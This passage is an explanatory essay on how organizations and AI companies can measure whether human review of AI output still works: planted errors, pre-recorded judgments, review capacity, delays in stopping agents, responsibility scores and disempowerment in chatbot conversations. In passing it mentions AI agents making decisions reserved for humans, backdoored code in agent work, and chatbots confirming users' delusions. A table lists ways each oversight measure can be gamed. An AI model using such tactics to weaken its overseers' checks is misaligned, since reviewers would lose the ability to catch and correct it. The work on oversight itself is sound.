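An organization can also plant errors deliberately, so that it knows how many there are to find. If it mixes 200 wrong recommendations into the ordinary work and reviewers catch 24, the catch rate is 12%, and the true rate is probably between 8% and 17% (a 95% confidence interval). With only 20 planted errors and two catches, the interval would be about 3% to 30%, which is too wide to be much use. Even with 200, a rise from 12% to 18% at the next test could easily be due to chance.

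In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) want AI companies to hide flaws, such as a code change with a backdoor, in the work of their AI agents and count how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. As precedents, they point out that American airport security projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays, and that clinical laboratories must process samples with known but undisclosed results or face sanctions. Their employer, Apollo Research, has run tests of this kind on automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI. They know of no published test of the human reviewers who come after those monitors.

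A laboratory experiment suggests that such a test could produce worrying results. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people who knew Python to complete six tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks, and the instructions had warned that those checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

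Confidence was therefore a poor guide, and so was visible activity. People who fixed a defect spent more of their time not typing (62%, compared with 43% for those who didn't), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A manager who judged engagement by keystrokes would have favored the wrong people. Those who fixed a defect also spent longer on the task (10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8), though some of the extra time presumably went into the repair.

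The share of defects fixed ranged from 8% in one task to 75% in another, so a company could make its reviewers look better by planting easier errors. To compare quarters, it needs errors of similar difficulty, but it can't keep reusing the same ones because reviewers will remember them.

Reviewers can also raise their score by rejecting more of everything. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, therefore recommend including cases known to be correct and counting false alarms as well. They combine the two with a standard measure from signal detection theory:

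d′ = z(share of errors flagged) − z(share of correct cases flagged)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 2% becomes about −2.05. A reviewer who flags 12% of errors and 2% of correct cases has a d′ of 0.88. A second reviewer, who flags 50% of errors and 30% of correct cases, has a d′ of 0.52. The second reviewer catches about four times as many errors, but mainly because she is more suspicious, and she is worse at telling good recommendations from bad ones. Her approach may still be better if a missed error would do serious harm.

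A test also has to resemble ordinary work. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI reviewer caught a third of the errors planted in financial drafts when it could look up one figure, and all of them when it could look up nine. The experiment involved no human reviewers, but people will probably also catch more if they have longer to check. If a company gives staff 20 minutes per case in the test and four in normal work, the test will probably overstate how many errors they normally catch.

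People behave differently when they suspect a test, so Pistillo and colleagues expect planted errors to make reviewers look better at detection than they are. Reviewers may also find the kinds of errors that are planted but miss kinds that nobody thought to plant. With AI agents, some errors should be planted in the intermediate steps, because *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing finished outputs doesn't reliably reveal errors there. Somebody has to remove every planted error before it takes effect, or an insurer testing its doctors will refuse care to a real patient.

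A low score doesn't show what caused it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes whether the relevant information reaches a supervisor in time, whether the supervisor notices it, and how they interpret it. Training won't help a clerk whose screen doesn't show the information needed to spot the error.

### Recording a judgment first

Planting errors in the system's recommendations tests how well reviewers catch mistakes, but it doesn't measure how much the system influences them in ordinary cases. Measuring that influence requires reviewers to write down their own view before they see the recommendation.

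Two reviewers can have the same override rate even if the system changes far more of one reviewer's decisions than the other's. For example, Anna and Ben each review 1,000 cases and override 30 recommendations, a rate of 3%. Anna's first judgment differs from the system's in 30 cases, and she keeps to it every time. Ben's differs in 150 cases, and he adopts the system's recommendation in 120 of them.

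That doesn't necessarily make Ben the worse reviewer. If the system was right in 110 of those 120 cases, he was wise to change his mind, and Anna may have been lucky or had easier cases. The warning sign would be Ben giving way just as readily when the system is wrong. An organization can check for this by planting a few errors among the cases where he records his view first.

To save time and discourage hasty first answers, an organization could record reviewers' first judgments in a random one in 20 cases, as long as it tells them only after they answer whether a recommendation will follow. A growing number of blank or hasty entries would be a reason to look more closely.

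### Time, practice and settings

Some indicators, such as the share of cases that staff have time to review properly, can be calculated without an experiment. Suppose a careful review takes four minutes and 10,000 cases arrive each month. Reviewing them all would take about 667 hours. If the staff have only 360 hours, they can properly review at most 54% of the cases, however conscientious they are. If the number of cases rises to 15,000 and the organization hires no more staff, that share falls to 36%.

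The four-minute estimate must come from watching people review carefully. If the organization measures current practice instead, it will find that reviews average a little over two minutes and conclude that it has exactly enough staff.

How quickly people can intervene also matters for AI agents, because an agent can keep acting until they do. Pistillo and colleagues propose adding up the time from the agent's action to the monitor's alert, from the alert to a person's review, and from the review to a fix. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run. Measuring only how fast people start reviewing would have missed most of the delay.

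A sudden rise in alerts can greatly lengthen the wait for human review. People at Anthropic read about 50 transcripts a week, and at that rate 5,000 alerts would take almost two years to clear. Staff would surely work faster in an emergency, but Pistillo and colleagues doubt that this would always be enough.

It is harder to tell from everyday results whether people can still do the work without the system. Gan and Gan model an organization that decides how much practice to pay for. With the best automated checker, the organization catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works, but it stops routine practice and catches only 21.5% when the checker first fails. With the weakest checker, it catches 86.8% in normal times and 75.0% at the start of a failure. These numbers come from the model's assumptions, not from a real organization, but they show why good results with a tool are no evidence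 of what will happen without it.

The tests without AI that Van de Sande and colleagues recommend for colonoscopy would reveal such a gap, and American nuclear regulators already require something similar. Reactor operators must pass an operating test every year. To keep active status, they must also work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter, and those who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. In aviation, by contrast, the Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines in 2013 to let pilots practice flying by hand, but a government auditor found in 2016 that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often pilots did so.

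Gan and Gan would also score the tool on its own. If its performance drops, the work may have changed in a way it can't handle, even though nobody has reported a fault. If people using the tool do worse than predicted from their own ability and the tool's combined, they may be deferring to it too much, or they and the tool may be relying on the same evidence. Small declines are hard to detect. With 100 errors and 100 correct cases, the standard error of d′ is about 0.25, so establishing a gradual loss takes several tests or results from many people.

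Authority can also move when staff skill and behavior stay the same. Imagine a bank whose software sends a loan application to staff whenever its confidence score is below 90%. The bank lowers the cutoff to 80%, so staff now see 800 applications a month instead of 2,000, and the software decides the other 1,200. Staff review applications as carefully as before, and their override rate may even go up even though they decide fewer cases, because the remaining ones are the hardest.

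A log of changes to the tool's thresholds, defaults and goals would reveal shifts in decision authority. Each entry should record who requested the change, who approved it, and how many of last month's decisions would have been different under the new setting. The Polish ministry's quiet adjustment of its profile targets would have stood out in such a log. The log should also cover vendor updates, which the organization may not hear about unless the contract requires it.

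Pistillo and colleagues suggest that AI companies list the decisions that only people may authorize, such as starting a large training run or deploying a model internally, and that any such decision an agent makes anyway be reported. Because the list establishes only who has formal authority, they also suggest planting flawed proposals among those that agents submit for approval and counting how many the responsible people reject.

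### A measure of human responsibility

Managers may want a single number for how much their staff contribute. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, developed one from information theory. It uses entropy, which measures uncertainty. For an action that people take with probability p and otherwise don't take, the entropy is

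H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 when both outcomes are equally likely and 0 when the outcome is certain. If Z is the final action and Y is the system's output, the share of responsibility that belongs to the human is

Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

The numerator is the uncertainty about the action that remains after one knows the system's output, and the denominator is the total uncertainty about the action. The score is 0 if staff always follow the system, because knowing its output then removes all the uncertainty, and 1 if the output gives no clue to what they will do.

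Suppose a system recommends approval in half of all cases and staff override 1% of its recommendations at random. Uncertainty about the final decision is 1 bit without knowing the system's recommendation and about 0.08 bits after knowing it, so the score is 0.08. This low score seems sensible because the system almost completely determines the decision.

But the score rises if the staff override more recommendations at random, even though this makes their decisions worse. If the system is right 98% of the time, the results are:

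| Random overrides | Responsibility score | Wrong decisions per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 |
| 1% | 0.08 | about 30 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 116 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 500 |

The score measures how well the system's output predicts a person's action, and 0 means the output predicts it exactly. It doesn't measure who investigated the case or whose judgment was good. Someone who ignores the case and tosses a coin gets a perfect score, while doing the opposite of every recommendation earns a 0 because the action is still fully predictable. A doctor who examines every patient thoroughly and always agrees with an excellent tool also gets 0, although she made the decisions herself.

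The score also depends on how common each outcome is. If a system flags only 2% of cases, randomly overriding 1% of its decisions produces a score of about 0.42 instead of 0.08. Ranking a fraud department against a loan department by their scores would therefore be a mistake.

Douer and Meyer designed the measure to expose situations where an organization holds someone responsible for outcomes they barely influence. They don't claim that a higher score is better. In their calculations, a person who uses the system optimally scores below 20% once the system is more than twice as good as the person at telling cases apart.

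Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the model's predictions on 60 students playing factory inspectors. The students judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective, while a red or green signal showed a system's classification. Their responsibility scores were close to the predictions in most conditions. The large exception was students with the harder version of the task and an accurate system, who scored 46% when the best use of the system would have given them 12%, because they trusted themselves too much. They would have made better decisions by following the signal.

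The calculation assumes that people's habits stay the same during data collection, but an early warning should detect changes in those habits. An organization could get around this by calculating the score every month and watching the trend. A steady fall might mean that the system has improved or that staff have stopped checking, and planted errors can help to tell which. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) describes its demonstration of the measure as a proof of concept and a first step toward practical use.

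### Indicators for a whole society

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues suggest ways to measure human influence in three areas:

- For the economy, they would track labor's share of national income and a separate share for AI. They would also track how many major corporate decisions AI mainly makes and how much money it spends unsupervised.
- For culture, they would compare how much widely consumed content comes from people and from AI, and follow how common and how deep relationships between people and AI become. They would also test how well leading AI systems can persuade people or invent new ideologies.
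- For politics, they would look at how complex laws are, what part AI plays in courts, policymaking and security, and whether voting and other democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes.

Labor's share of income is the easiest indicator to obtain because statisticians already publish it. It has stayed around 60% in the United States for more than a century, so a lasting fall would be significant. But people can lose influence long before they lose pay, as in Poland, where clerks still drew their salaries while a formula settled many of their cases.

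The share of corporate decisions made mainly by AI would be a more informative indicator than the amount AI spends without human approval, but it is much harder to measure. In a survey, most companies would probably name the nominal decision-maker. To find out who really decides, researchers would have to record employees' judgments before they see the AI's recommendation, or plant test proposals, at a sample of companies. Unapproved spending is easier to count, though a company could remove a million payments from the total by having one employee approve them in a batch.

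Complex laws are a weak sign of AI influence, because legislators can write incomprehensible laws without AI. A more direct test would be to ask legislators to explain, without using AI, what a bill they have just voted for would do.

Kulveit and colleagues also want early warnings of losses of human influence in one area that speed up losses in another, for example through AI's role in lobbying. They don't settle how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence, or when the loss becomes critical. Without those answers, a fall in labor's share of income from 60% to 50% would be a reason to investigate, but nobody could say how close the loss was to becoming irreversible.

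### Searching conversations for disempowerment

*Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026, is the largest attempt so far to measure disempowerment directly, but it covers individuals, not institutions. Researchers from Anthropic and two other institutions analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest for disempowerment, from "none" to "severe". The researchers did not see what users had written.

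Under one research definition, people are disempowered to the extent that they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgments that aren't authentically their own, or act against their own values. Deferring to an AI doesn't by itself meet this definition, since a person who lets Claude choose a route or a recipe may be well served. By contrast, someone who sends a breakup message that Claude wrote and then says "it wasn't me" has acted in a way they don't recognize as their own.

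A conversation seldom reveals what a person really values, so the study mainly counted conversations with the potential for disempowerment. The most common severe form was the potential to distort someone's view of reality, for instance by confirming a belief that the government was persecuting them. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. They found people acting on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and people regretting actions they had handed to the AI in 0.018%. They think the true rates are probably higher, because few people return to the same conversation to say they regret something.

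The potential for disempowerment varied widely by topic, which the averages don't show. It was at least moderate in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

The ratings warrant some caution. In a check against human raters, more than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of the human's, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts a moderate case rated severe as agreement. Counts of rare problems are also very sensitive to small error rates. If the model wrongly rated one in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, it would produce 750 false cases in 1.5 million conversations. The study found about 1,140 in total with severe potential for distorting reality.

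The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a change of topics can't fully explain the increase. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started giving ratings, and the researchers can't separate these causes from changes in the models.

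Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential than to others. Customer satisfaction is therefore a bad warning signal, and training models to please users could make the problem worse.

The study measures disempowerment, which differs from a loss of real authority. A manager who signs every recommendation unread has given up real authority, but she isn't disempowered by the study's measure if the results match her values and she understands the situation. A user with full control over a decision can still base it on a delusion that a chatbot encouraged, and so be disempowered. An organization that wants to know who settles its decisions would also need the workplace tests.

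### A panel of indicators

No single measure is enough to show that decision authority has shifted, but a few together can rule out many innocent explanations. If staff performance without the tool falls while staff still catch the same share of deliberately planted errors, they are probably relying on the tool for their checking. If both measures hold steady and staff override the tool less often, the tool has probably improved.

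| Indicator | Data source | Worrying change | Possible false alarm | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught, with false alarms | Test cases mixed into normal work | Staff catch fewer errors of similar difficulty | Harder errors or a small sample | Plant easy errors or warn the reviewers |
| Changes of mind after seeing the output | Judgments recorded beforehand | Staff give way more often when the system is wrong | Unusually difficult cases | Enter vague first judgments |
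| Share of cases that staff have time to review | Case numbers, staff hours and timed careful reviews | The share falls | Cases have become simpler | Shorten the official review time |
| Performance without the system | Regular tests with it switched off | Scores fall over several tests | Different cases or tired staff | Test only the best people |
| Changes to settings and goals | Automatic log, including vendor updates | Decisions move without approval from anyone entitled to give it | Routine corrections | Split a large change into small ones |
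| Time from an agent's action to a fix | Monitoring records | Delays grow, especially when alerts surge | One complicated incident | Close alerts without solving the problem |
| Responsibility score | Recommendations and final actions | A long fall, with fewer planted errors caught | A better system | Override at random |
| AI's share of major corporate decisions | First judgments or planted proposals at sampled companies | The share rises and people can't explain or reverse the decisions | Companies have started reporting AI use more honestly | Add a human signature |
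| Signs of disempowerment in conversations | Samples rated by a model and checked by people | The rate rises among similar users and topics | People confide more | Tune the rating model to find less |

Whoever runs the tests shouldn't depend on good results. Pistillo and colleagues want independent examiners or government assessors to check what AI companies report, and the same reasoning applies to an insurer that saves money when doctors agree with its software.

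Planted errors have the best track record. Airports and laboratories use them routinely, and in the experiment with programmers they revealed failures that confidence ratings missed. Tests without the system are also established practice in nuclear power. Douer and Meyer's score has worked reasonably well on simple laboratory tasks, and human raters have partly checked the conversation ratings. The other indicators, including the societal measure, are still only proposals. Gan and Gan describe their testing method as a set of proposed questions, not a validated checklist.

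Even the established tests measure only how people perform now. Nobody has shown that a decline in any of these indicators reliably comes before a loss of real authority, or how far in advance. Gan and Gan propose a study that could help test this. An organization would introduce a checking tool to its teams in random order and repeatedly test everyone without it, using the teams still waiting for the tool as a comparison. Many companies already introduce software in stages and could do this at modest cost. But they would have to run the first test before the tool arrives, because they can't measure afterwards how well staff managed without it.
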